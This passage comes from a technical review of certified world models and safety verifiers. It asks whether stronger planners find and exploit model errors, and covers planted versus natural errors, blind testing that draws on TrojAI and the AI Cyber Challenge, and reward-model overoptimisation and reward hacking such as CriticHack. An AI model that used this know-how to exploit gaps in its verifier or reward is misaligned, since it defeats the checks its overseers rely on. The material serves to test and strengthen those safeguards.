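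However, a single region where the model is badly wrong can make the theorem useless. If the model assigns probability 1 to the robot stopping at a given point, but the robot always slides past it on the wet floor, δ equals 1. The safe horizon then drops to 1.1 steps, even if the rest of the model is perfect. The theory gives useful guidance about small errors spread through the whole model, but very little about large errors in rare places, which critics worry about most.

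Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a longer horizon increases the number of policies that can look best in some model. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies. Typically only one of them can be best if the planner considers just the next reward, but at least 256 can be if the horizon is long enough. The researchers then measured lost reward, not accidents, on 1,000 random problems of this size, using models estimated from 5 to 50 short trial runs. The true objective had an effective horizon of 100 steps, but planning with a much shorter horizon gave the best results on average, and the best horizon grew as the model got more data.

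A longer horizon can also make a planner weaker. Jiang and colleagues tested a search algorithm with an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulations. An intermediate depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. *HaM-World* (2026), which presents a learned world model for control tasks, reports that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks it compared. At 20 steps, results on three of them were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the model's usual setting of 6. Experimenters who raise the horizon should therefore check that the planner has enough computing power for it.

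Average prediction error cannot substitute for δ either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on one task and found that the version with the best one-step predictions was the worst for long-range planning. A possible reason is that the more accurate model led the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the study cannot confirm this because it compared only three versions, which also differed in how much past information they used.

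### Widening the range of plans

A planner that may use only the main aisles will never reach the wet patch, however long it searches. If it may use any aisle at any speed, it has more ways to find a mistake in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some reversal is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough. With such a set, if some policies do better than others in each of two models, and the models do not put all the policies in the same order, at least one pair of policies will have opposite rankings in the two models.

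A set of policies is rich enough if it contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from its own. If some slight change to these probabilities improves results in one model and worsens them in the other, the two models rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. Otherwise, any slight change that improves results in one model also improves them in the other. The paper proves that this agreement then extends to all policies, so the two models rank them in the same order.

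Removing the bad policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for policies that come within any fixed distance of the best. Limiting the choice to a few policies sometimes helps. Suppose a robot works in two rooms and earns a point for each step it spends sorting in room A or packing in room B. One policy does the right job in both rooms, one does the wrong job in both, and one always sorts. If the robot is equally likely to start in either room, always sorting comes second under any model of how the robot moves between them, so errors in that part of the model can't change the ranking. Nobody has found a general rule for which small sets of policies have this property.

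A certificate is false only when the model's error moves a plan across the safety limit, and a reversed ranking doesn't always do this. If the model predicts that route A takes 30 seconds and route B takes 31, but B is actually faster, the ranking is wrong, yet both routes may be safe. A model can also rank every route correctly and still issue a false certificate. If it halves the risk of every route, their order by risk stays the same, but a route with a true risk of 0.16 per cent has a predicted risk of 0.08 per cent and gets a certificate under a limit of 0.1 per cent.

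The theorem therefore supports the critics' claim that imperfect models contain errors that planners can find, but it doesn't predict how many certified plans will be unsafe. An experiment could widen the range of allowed plans in stages, from fixed routes in the main aisles to all aisles, then any speed, then actions that move shelves or make people step aside. Each stage adds safe plans as well as unsafe ones, so the failure rate could rise or fall. The last stage would also test Omohundro's concession that an adversary may be able to make the model's assumptions false.

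### If the model contains the truth

The proponents' central claim has a short proof. For each state and action, a cautious model gives a set of probability distributions over the next state, and under containment the true distribution is always in that set. Let Wₖ(s) be the worst-case probability that a plan has caused an accident by its end, if k steps remain and the robot is in state s. The state includes a record of past accidents, so W₀(s) is 1 if there has been one and 0 otherwise. The verifier works backwards from the end of the plan:

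Wₖ₊₁(s) = the largest value of Σ P(s′) Wₖ(s′) over all distributions P in the set.

Let Rₖ(s) be the true probability of an accident. With no steps left, R₀ and W₀ are equal. Now suppose Rₖ is never greater than Wₖ. If T is the true distribution, then

Rₖ₊₁(s) = Σ T(s′) Rₖ(s′) ≤ Σ T(s′) Wₖ(s′) ≤ Wₖ₊₁(s).

The last step holds because T is in the set, so its sum cannot exceed the largest sum in the set. Repeating the argument for each step of the plan shows that the true risk is never above the worst-case risk. If the verifier certifies only plans whose worst-case risk is within the limit, the true risk of every certified plan is also within the limit.

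The proof doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan or whether it was trying to cause a collision. If containment holds and the verifier is sound, theory predicts no undetected unsafe plans at any planner strength. In the formula for n candidates, q is then zero, so the bound is also zero.

Containment may also hold in most places but fail in a few. A plan's true risk is then at most its certified risk plus v, the probability that the plan reaches a place where containment fails. The proof still applies until the plan reaches such a place. A weak planner's route might have a 0.01 per cent chance of straying onto the wet patch, which would raise a certified limit of 0.1 per cent to 0.11 per cent. A strong planner's route might cross the patch every time, so v would be 1 and the certificate would provide no guarantee.

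Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether v rises with planner strength, which experimenters can measure directly in a simulator. They know the true distribution at every step, so they can record how often a plan takes an action where that distribution lies outside the model's set. This measure is more sensitive than counting accidents, because many trips across a wet floor end without an accident.

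The drawback of containment is that the verifier refuses some safe plans. Ben-Haim measures caution by how many margins of error a decision maker allows for. Suppose the risk limit is 0.1 per cent. The estimated risk is 0.04 per cent for a dry route, with a margin of 0.01, and 0.03 per cent for a shortcut, with a margin of 0.04. With no allowance for error, the shortcut looks safer. Allowing for two margins gives worst-case risks of 0.06 per cent for the dry route and 0.11 per cent for the shortcut, so the verifier refuses the shortcut. Allowing for seven margins rules out both routes.

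Some refusals occur because the proof allows the true distribution to change at every step, so the verifier also has to account for a floor that is wet one second and dry the next. If the floor is either always wet or always dry, and the engineers don't know which, the verifier may refuse a route that would be safe in both cases.

A stronger planner can make up for part of this loss. If the verifier certifies one useful plan in 1,000, a planner that tries a single plan will almost always fail. One that tries 1,000 independent plans will succeed 63 per cent of the time, and one that tries 5,000 more than 99 per cent of the time. Under containment, the extra attempts complete more tasks without adding unsafe plans, so proponents should expect coverage to rise with planner strength while the failure count stays at zero.

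### Competence and aim

A competent planner may have information that the floor near the loading dock is wet, even if the certified model leaves this out. The planner's goal determines whether that information makes it safer. A planner whose goal is to deliver the pallet intact will avoid the wet patch. One that only maximises its score in the certified model won't use the information, and one told to find failures will head for the patch.

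The effect can be large. Suppose again that q is 0.0001 and the planner has 10,000 certified candidates, but it can now recognise 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. If it discards the ones it recognises, the upper bound on its failure rate falls from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent. A planner with the same knowledge and the same amount of search that looks for them instead finds at least one in 59 per cent of tasks.

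A more competent planner could therefore fail less often, contrary to what critics expect, but that would be weak support for verified world models because the planner would be avoiding mistakes that the verifier missed. People want certificates so that they do not have to trust the planner, but they would still have to trust it if the lower failure rate depended on its having benign goals.

The experimenter can separate a planner's strength from its aim by running each planner once with an ordinary task and once with instructions to find certified plans that fail. The ordinary runs estimate how often failures happen when the planner neither seeks nor avoids them. The hostile runs test whether failures exist, but don't measure how often ordinary planning would reach them. If a strong planner searches for failures and finds none, that is better evidence for the proponents than a low failure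 count from ordinary runs.

*Embedded Agency* gives a reason to test strong planners as well as weak ones. It distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break the measure's link to what people want, and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. The mildest is picking options whose scores are high partly by luck, as in the optimizer's curse. The last is deliberate exploitation by an adversary, which may not appear until the search is powerful. If this is right, a flat failure curve among weak planners is weak evidence about strong ones. The argument is theoretical and gives no estimate of the planner strength at which the failure rate would change.

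### Measuring strength on separate tasks

The experimenter needs to measure each planner's strength on tasks that are not used to count failures. The planner's score in the certified model is a bad measure, because crossing the wet patch improves that score. If the experimenter ranked planners by it, planners would look strong because they exploited the error, and the failure rate would appear to rise with strength by definition.

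A better test of planner strength uses other warehouses in which the certified model matches the reference environment exactly. Planners have no model errors to exploit there, so they can do well only by planning well. The experimenter could record the share of tasks completed and how close each route is to the fastest possible one. These tests should come before the main experiment, so that nobody can change the strength ranking after seeing which planners failed.

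They also show whether a control worked as intended. If a planner with a 20-step horizon does no better than one with a 6-step horizon in the error-free warehouses, it isn't stronger in any useful sense, and equal failure rates in the main experiment wouldn't support either side. It makes sense to plot failures against measured strength as well as the control's setting. Planners of different kinds, such as a search algorithm and a large language model, can then go on the same graph if the experimenter gives them the same goal and the same number of attempts at the verifier.

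## Planted and natural errors in the certified model

A planner can exploit a certified model only where the model is wrong, so the outcome of a test depends on which errors it contains. Experimenters can add errors on purpose (*planted errors*) or use the ones that arise when a model is built or learned (*natural errors*).

Planted errors make a low failure count easier to interpret. If a strong planner submits 3,000 certified plans and none is unsafe, either the model has no dangerous errors or the planner missed them. An experimenter who knows where the errors are can tell which explanation is right. Planted errors show what planners do once a model contains a certain mistake, but not how often careful engineers leave such mistakes in a model, because the experimenter put them there. Measuring how often that happens requires a test with natural errors.

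### Four properties to vary

A small transition model with illustrative numbers shows how to vary planted errors. A robot passes ten junctions between the bay and the dock and takes one of four lanes at each, so it has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible routes. In the certified model, each lane has a collision risk of 0.005 per cent, so every route has a risk of about 0.05 per cent. This is below the limit of 0.1 per cent, so the verifier certifies every route. A full test would also include routes that the verifier should refuse.

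In the reference environment, one lane at each junction is a ramp, and the robot's brakes overheat if it takes a particular series of ramps. The planted error is that the certified model leaves out brake temperature.

| Property | Settings to compare |
|---|---|
| Size | Hot brakes add 0.04, 1 or 50 percentage points to the collision risk |
| Rarity | The series has one, three or five ramps, which 25%, 1.6% or 0.1% of routes include |
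| Steps to reach the error | The five ramps are at junctions 1 to 5, or at junctions 6 to 10 |
| Gain | In the model, the series takes as long as other lanes, or saves 20 seconds |

An extra 0.04 points brings the true risk to 0.09 per cent, so the certificate is still correct. An extra 1 or 50 points makes it false. A planner with no information about the brakes chooses the ramps equally often whether the error is 1 point or 50, so the share of unsafe plans is the same, but the larger error causes nearly 50 times as many collisions.

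Small errors can also combine. If the ramps at junctions 1 to 5 add 0.04 points and those at junctions 6 to 10 add another 0.04, neither set alone makes a certificate false, but a route with both has a risk of 0.13 per cent. Software testers often plant only small, single faults because they assume that tests which catch those will also catch complex faults that combine several. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls this the coupling effect. Experimenters can't rely on it here, because neither error alone causes a failure that a test could catch.

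Some planted errors should lie inside the model's margin of caution and some outside it. If the model allows for stopping distances up to twice the normal one, a floor that increases the distance by half is inside the margin, so containment still holds and no certificate should be false. A floor that triples the distance is outside the margin, so a certificate can be false.

An error can be rare because few routes trigger it or because it depends on conditions the planner can't control. For example, few random routes include five ramps in a row, but a planner can choose such a route on every trip. If an error occurs only when rain has made the floor wet, the choice of route can't make rain more frequent. Experimenters should record the two kinds of rarity separately, because only the first gives a strong planner more chances to fail.

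Moving the five ramps from the first half of the route to the second increases the number of steps needed to reach the error but doesn't make it rarer, since one route in 1,024 includes the series either way. A planner that searches only over the first five lanes and picks the rest at random can find the early series but will find the late one only by chance. The difficulty of finding the error also depends on whether each step towards it looks good. If every ramp saves four seconds in the model, a planner that changes one lane at a time and keeps the improvements needs only 30 comparisons to find the best lane at all ten junctions. If the model gives the 20-second saving only for the complete series, a partial series looks no better than any other route, and random search needs about 1,024 attempts on average.

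### Why an error without gain should give a flat curve

Suppose a computer draws at random which lane is the ramp at each of the first five junctions, and the certified model treats all lanes alike. Nothing the planner can see is connected to the draw. Whichever route r it picks, the chance that r includes the five ramps is (1/4)⁵, so

P(unsafe) = Σ P(planner picks r) × P(r includes the five ramps) = Σ P(planner picks r) × 1/1,024 = 1/1,024.

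The failure rate is about 0.1 per cent whether the planner tries one route or compares all million. The computer has to repeat the draw for every task because a strong planner may choose the same route each time, and a single draw would then make all of its plans unsafe or none of them.

If the certified model makes the series 20 seconds faster, the series beats every other route, and the failure rate equals the upper bound for independent candidates. That bound is 9 per cent for a planner that compares 100 random routes and 62 per cent for one that compares 1,000.

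The condition without gain is therefore a check on the experiment. If failures still rise with planner strength in that condition, something other than selection for the error is causing the increase. The planner may have been given data on which earlier plans failed in the reference environment, or stronger planners may make longer trips and pass more junctions.

Experimenters also need to check that each planted error has an effect. *Fault-Based Testing* describes planted program faults that no test can reveal, because the altered program behaves exactly like the original, and others that are useless because almost every test reveals them. With a million routes, a computer can confirm that an error makes some certified routes unsafe but not most of them. This check has to compare the routes with the reference environment, not with the model as it was before planting, which may have errors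 of its own. In the textbook's example, one planted fault escaped a test because the original program, which was believed to be correct, already had a fault that produced the same wrong output.

Errors in the same model can hide one another. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched real software for security vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, describes a program in which one shallow bug kept causing time-outs, which prevented the search from reaching two others. A planner looking for the fastest route has even less reason to keep searching once it finds an error that shortens the route. To avoid this problem, experimenters can plant one error per model, or correct each error after a planner has used it and then repeat the test.

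Another of the contest's bugs crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded correct findings. A warehouse simulator that cools the brakes after every trip could similarly miss an error that appears only when the brakes are still warm from the previous trip.

### Three sources of natural error

A model learned from limited data will have errors in places the data rarely cover. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot then chooses a shortcut it has rarely visited, because the expected reward is high. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it is used by forklifts the robot has never encountered.

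Suppose a forklift crosses the shortcut on one trip in 50. After 20 trips, there is a 67 per cent chance that the robot has never encountered one, and a model that copies observed frequencies will then give forklifts a probability of zero. A cautious model would instead use an upper limit, which is about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence after 20 trips without a forklift, so the verifier would refuse the shortcut.

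The experimenter can vary the amount of data but can't choose where the errors fall. This makes the test more realistic, because errors may coincide with attractive shortcuts without anyone arranging it. If the data come from a simulator, the experimenter can still compare every learned probability with the true one, but this isn't possible with data from a real warehouse, where the true probabilities are unknown. Delgrange also notes that current methods for estimating a learned model's error often assume fixed data or complete exploration. Neither assumption holds once a stronger planner starts visiting new places.

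Engineers also create errors when they simplify. Suppose the certified model divides the floor into one-metre squares and checks positions once a second. If a robot and a person in neighbouring squares swap places within that second, the model never puts both in one square, and the verifier certifies the move. A finer simulator that checks 100 times a second shows them colliding. Such errors are fairly easy to find because the experimenter can run the finer simulator as often as necessary and from any starting point. But the finer simulator has simplifications of its own, and it is usually too large for anyone to calculate exact probabilities. A simulator built from physical equations is a better check than a learned one because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it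 generalises.

Tests on hardware are the most realistic check of the model. An engineering model might calculate the robot's stopping distance as v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, the result is 0.34 metres on a dry floor with μ = 0.6 and 1.02 metres on a wet one with μ = 0.2. The formula also assumes that the brakes act at full force immediately and that the load doesn't shift. Tests on a real robot can reveal errors in the friction value and in both of these assumptions, as well as in assumptions that nobody thought to list.

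The disadvantage of hardware tests is that people learn the truth only through measurement, which is slow. At two minutes a run, the 3,000 clean runs needed to confirm a single plan would take 100 hours. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated robot world models both in simulation and on hardware. It had 484 failed action sequences from one set of simulated tasks, but only 15 in each hardware evaluation. Hardware tests are therefore best for errors that make failure likely, and for checking whether the simulator left out something important.

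### Errors in assumptions

A model can have the right failure rate for every part and still be wrong about how often parts fail together. Suppose a robot has a main brake and a backup brake, and each fails on one trip in 1,000. If the model treats the failures as independent, it puts the chance of losing both at one in a million. But a flat battery may disable both brakes on one trip in 10,000. Each brake's overall failure rate is still one in 1,000, so testing the brakes separately would confirm the model's rates, even though the true chance of losing both is about 100 times the certified figure.

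Even without information about the battery, a stronger planner will cause the shared failure more often if the fastest routes have many ramps and ramps drain the battery. Experimenters can plant such an error by giving the two brakes a common cause of failure in the reference environment and leaving it out of the certified model.

The same mistake can affect the safeguards. Wang and colleagues observe that when a world model also proposes or evaluates actions, shared data and internal representations can make its parts fail together. If a runtime monitor is trained on the same trips as the certified model, neither will predict a forklift on the shortcut. Multiplying their separate failure rates would therefore underestimate how many unsafe plans go undetected.

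### Using planted errors to estimate natural ones

Software testers have used planted faults to estimate how many faults a program still contains. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills. In a planner test, an error would count as found when a planner gets a certificate for an unsafe plan that depends on it. Suppose the experimenter plants 50 errors, and the planners find 40 of them along with 12 natural ones. If they found the same share of both kinds, then

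natural errors in all ≈ 12 × 50/40 = 15,

which leaves three natural errors that nobody has found.

This *error seeding* works only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the 12 natural errors the planners found were only one in five, the model had 60 and still contains 48. *Fault-Based Testing* compares wrongly assuming equal difficulty to counting trout by tagging chub, which is unreliable if one species is easier to catch.

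DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that teams in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and 18 natural ones. From these figures, Mills's formula estimates about 23 natural vulnerabilities in all. But Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct natural vulnerabilities among the teams' finds, more than the estimated total. They also count 63 planted vulnerabilities, after leaving out five software projects that the organisers did not score. With 25 natural finds, the formula gives 29 if 63 vulnerabilities were planted and 32 if 70 were. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how people count the vulnerabilities, and it also assumes that the planted and natural ones were equally easy to find.

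Planted and natural vulnerabilities may not have been equally easy for weaker systems to find. In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and one natural one (DARPA, 2024). A year later, natural vulnerabilities made up a quarter of the finds. The systems may have become relatively better at finding natural vulnerabilities, but the organisers had also moved from five software repositories to 28, so we can't tell from these figures which change explains the increase.

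### Comparing the finds of two planners

Biologists estimate a fish population by catching and tagging some fish, releasing them, and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. The Air Force report credits M. Hyman with applying this *capture-recapture* method to software by having two people debug the same program separately. His version needs no planted errors, so two independent planners could replace the debuggers. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25/6, or about 83.

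In the report's example, the program has 100 errors. An overlap of five would have given an estimate of exactly 100, and an overlap of four would have given 125. When two debuggers find 25 errors each, with four in common, the estimate is 156, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 88 to 328.

The method also assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the planners search independently. Suppose a model has 100 errors, and each planner has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5 per cent chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each planner finds 22 errors and the two share about 16, so the estimated total is only about 30. Two language models trained on similar data could produce this kind of underestimate because they would tend to find the same easy errors. If the planners use very different methods, the overlap may be too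 small and the estimate too high.

The Air Force report's remedy is to sort errors by difficulty and estimate the number in each class separately. In one example, a program has 2,000 errors, of which 1,200 are easy, 600 medium and 200 hard. Pooling the errors found gives an estimate of about 1,700, while separate estimates are exactly right for the easy and medium classes. But the second debugger finds no hard errors, so the method gives no estimate for the hard errors, which a much stronger planner might still find.

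An ordinary planner is a poor source of such counts because it keeps using whichever error saves the most time. Hostile runs would give longer lists of errors if the planners look for as many different unsafe plans as possible. Even then, the estimate covers only errors that such planners can find.

### Whether planted errors are too easy to exploit

Proponents can object that an experimenter who wants failures will put an obvious trap beside an attractive shortcut. The AI Cyber Challenge gives this objection some support. Zhang and colleagues tested its 63 planted vulnerabilities with a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs. The technique found 34, made up of 30 of the 40 in C programs and four of the 23 in Java programs. The organisers had deliberately made some of the planted vulnerabilities easy, to test whether the competing systems could repair bugs.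 Without the same figure for natural vulnerabilities, these results don't prove that the planted ones were easier to find.

In an earlier study, however, faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Andrews, a computer scientist at the University of Western Ontario, studied programs with known faults and large collections of tests in 2005, and found that faults a computer generated by making small changes to the code resembled real faults more closely. Planted errors can be too hard to detect as well as too easy, so experimenters have to measure their difficulty.

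*Matched natural-error runs* can test whether planted errors affect planners the way natural errors do. The experimenter first builds a certified model in the ordinary way, for instance from limited data, and finds some of its natural errors by comparing it with the reference environment. They record each error's size, its rarity, the number of steps needed to reach it, and the gain it offers. They then plant errors with the same four values in a corrected copy of the model and run the same planners on both models. If the failure curves agree, planted errors are a reasonable substitute, and the experimenter can plant as many as a precise comparison needs. If the curves differ, the experimenter should give more weight to the natural-error runs.

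Matching planted errors to natural ones also has a weakness, because the experimenter can copy only natural errors that somebody has found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest. Comparing the model with the reference environment at every state, without using a planner, reduces this bias but is possible only in a small simulator.

### Keeping the errors secret

Critics worry instead that an engineer who has been told about the wet patch could widen the model's margin there or tune the runtime monitor to detect slipping, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. *Fault-Based Testing* likewise argues that if testers seed faults and design their tests to catch those particular faults, they can no longer use the results to estimate how many other faults there are.

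A third party can prevent this by planting the errors in secret. The engineers first finalise the model's margins, the verifier and the monitor. The third party may then alter the model, without saying whether, where or how often it has done so. Some models should have no planted errors, so that nobody can succeed by assuming there is one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, eight of the 48 scored projects had no planted vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of the planted ones by hand so that language models couldn't recognise them from their training data.

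TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, did this on a large scale. Its test team built 19,264 AI models and put a *trojan*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, in about half of them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Other teams wrote software to detect the trojans. The test team ran this software on models that those teams had never seen, on machines without internet access, and limited how often each team could submit. It also ran the software on the models it had published for training, to measure how much better the detectors did on models their designers had seen. A planner test could make the same comparison by running the safeguards on one set of errors that the engineers have seen and another that they haven't.

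TrojAI also showed that natural errors complicate a blind test. The detectors often raised false alarms about models that were just bad at classifying some images. Some models had also learned misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers could exploit these much like a planted trojan. A certified model will also contain natural errors, so the third party should trace each unsafe plan to its cause and compare that cause with the secret list. If the cause isn't on the list, the planner has found a natural error, which the experimenter should count separately.

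A third party that chooses the errors in secret could choose unfair ones. Both sides can agree beforehand on ranges for the errors' size, rarity, steps and gain, and on how many errors should lie outside the model's margins. A computer can then draw the errors at random from those ranges, and the third party can publish the full list after the test.

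## Results from optimising against learned rewards and learned world models

The closest existing experiments optimise against a learned reward or world model, then compare the results with the true reward or the real environment. None of these learned models has a formal safety certificate, so the experiments can't count plans that were proved safe and then caused harm. They do measure what happens when optimisation gets stronger while the model's errors remain, which is the mechanism behind the critics' prediction.

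### The gold-and-proxy design

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model makes mistakes, so an answer can score well without being good. Measuring how often this happens is expensive if people have to judge every answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a second, larger reward model. This "gold" model, whose judgements were treated as correct, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, optimised answers against a proxy, and recorded the gold score. In a planner test, the certified model would serve as the proxy and the reference environment as the gold model.

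They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, like the warehouse planner that compares n routes. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly adjusts the *policy*, here the language model that writes the answers, towards higher proxy scores. The amount of optimisation was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the final distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

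best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy. Both α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the gain disappear sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is highest when the chatbot compares about 148 answers, and comparing about 24 million would cancel the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

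The optimizer's curse alone would not produce this shape. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the chosen answer would be worse than its proxy score suggested, but a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues think the decline occurs mainly because heavy optimisation finds answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy predicts the gold score less well.

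This fits the critics' prediction, because more search eventually made the results worse. However, a fall in the average score is different from a plan crossing a safety limit. The proxy also gives each answer a single estimated score and never declines to score one, whereas proponents want a model that gives a range that contains the true value.

### Larger policies and more capable agents

Gao and colleagues also compared a policy with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with one of 6 billion, optimising both against the same proxy. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. A second proxy gave similar results.

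This is weak evidence against the idea that a more competent planner exploits a model more, because the researchers tested only two sizes, one five times as large as the other. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

In the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt got a less reassuring result when they varied the capability of agents trained on faulty rewards. The true reward sometimes dropped abruptly as capability rose, so extrapolating from weak agents is risky. The early evidence on capability was therefore mixed, but the evidence on search was clearer.

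The two optimisation methods also show why experimenters need an independent measure of planner strength. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n before its gold score peaked, so equal divergence did not mean equal optimisation. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. In a planner test, however, the equivalent of the proxy score is the score in the certified model, which errors in the model can inflate.

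### How the limit depends on data

More training data made the proxies more robust, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified setting, the true rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and all information about them comes from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no method of choosing can gain more than

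σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

on average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. A policy knows nothing about the other answers, so it can't do better than find the best of these 2pM. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. Raising pM from 1,000 to a million increases the limit from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, or by 38 per cent.

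The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score across all numbers of candidates. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak and a straight line in log M explained 99.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The square-root version predicted significantly better for both larger proxies with error-free labels.

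The formula connects planner strength to the evidence behind the model. The KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1 for large n, and the paper's bounds imply that the number of candidates worth comparing grows at a rate between √M and M. An experiment could therefore hide an effect of planner strength if it gives the strong planner a better-informed model than it gives the weak one.

The theory also predicts a plateau, while the earlier curves fall. In the theory, each answer's proxy score is its expected true reward given the data. The chosen answer's true reward therefore equals its proxy score on average, so further search cannot lower the average true reward. That average can fall only if the proxy is overconfident about some answers. This gives proponents some support, but as with Smith and Winkler's correction, handling uncertainty correctly removes the harm from extra search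 only on average.

### When success and one failure rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure without the falling gold score that would show researchers something is wrong. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The training reward came from Robometer, a model that scores robot behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. The simulator separately recorded which drawer had opened.

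Before training, the arm opened the correct drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers used the simulator's own record of success as the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The success rate alone would not have revealed this difference in failures, because it rose in both cases.

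Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent. Most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise, so the overall figure hid the problem.

The explanation starts from a standard result about optimisation with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original policy. The best policy changes the probability of each attempt τ from π₀(τ) to

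π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β),

where r is the reward. When optimisation is weak (β is large), an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. The remaining failures therefore averaged about 0.18. As a rough calculation, suppose every attempt scored its group's average and 1/β were 2. Successes would then rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, both at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

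As optimisation gets stronger, its results depend more on the attempts with the very highest scores. If many of those are wrong-drawer failures, they begin to replace successes. This happened in two runs of a separate experiment, where the robot could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined its movements.

The researchers also predicted where the problem would occur before they trained anything. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two starting positions, so the researchers expected the problem when a decoy of nearly the same red stood there. In that arrangement, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 per cent, but in two other arrangements it reduced them from 18 per cent to zero. Across both tasks, the same rule correctly predicted the result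 in all nine studies, seven of them before training.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of 120 trials. After training in simulation with Robometer, it did so in 24.2 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record of success.

The stacking task provides the clearest evidence here for the role of gain in planted errors. The same kind of optimisation either increased a failure or eliminated it, depending on whether the failure scored better than the alternative. Critics are right that stronger optimisation causes more failures when an error makes a failure look attractive, but this is not true of every error.

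Luo and colleagues then repaired the reward. After each attempt, the simulator moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and Robometer scored new images of the scene, so opening the wrong drawer no longer earned credit. Success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, again within the margin of error. The repair needed no labelled examples, but somebody first had to understand the kind of error. It also applied only to a reward, and the failures were mistakes about the task, not breaches of a safety limit.

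### Training inside an imperfect world model

A learned world model is closer to a certified model than a reward model is, because it predicts the consequences of behaviour instead of only scoring it. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is a well-known early example of training an agent inside one. In recent robotics work, the model often generates video. The policy proposes a movement, the model generates the next few frames, and the policy reacts to them as if they were real.

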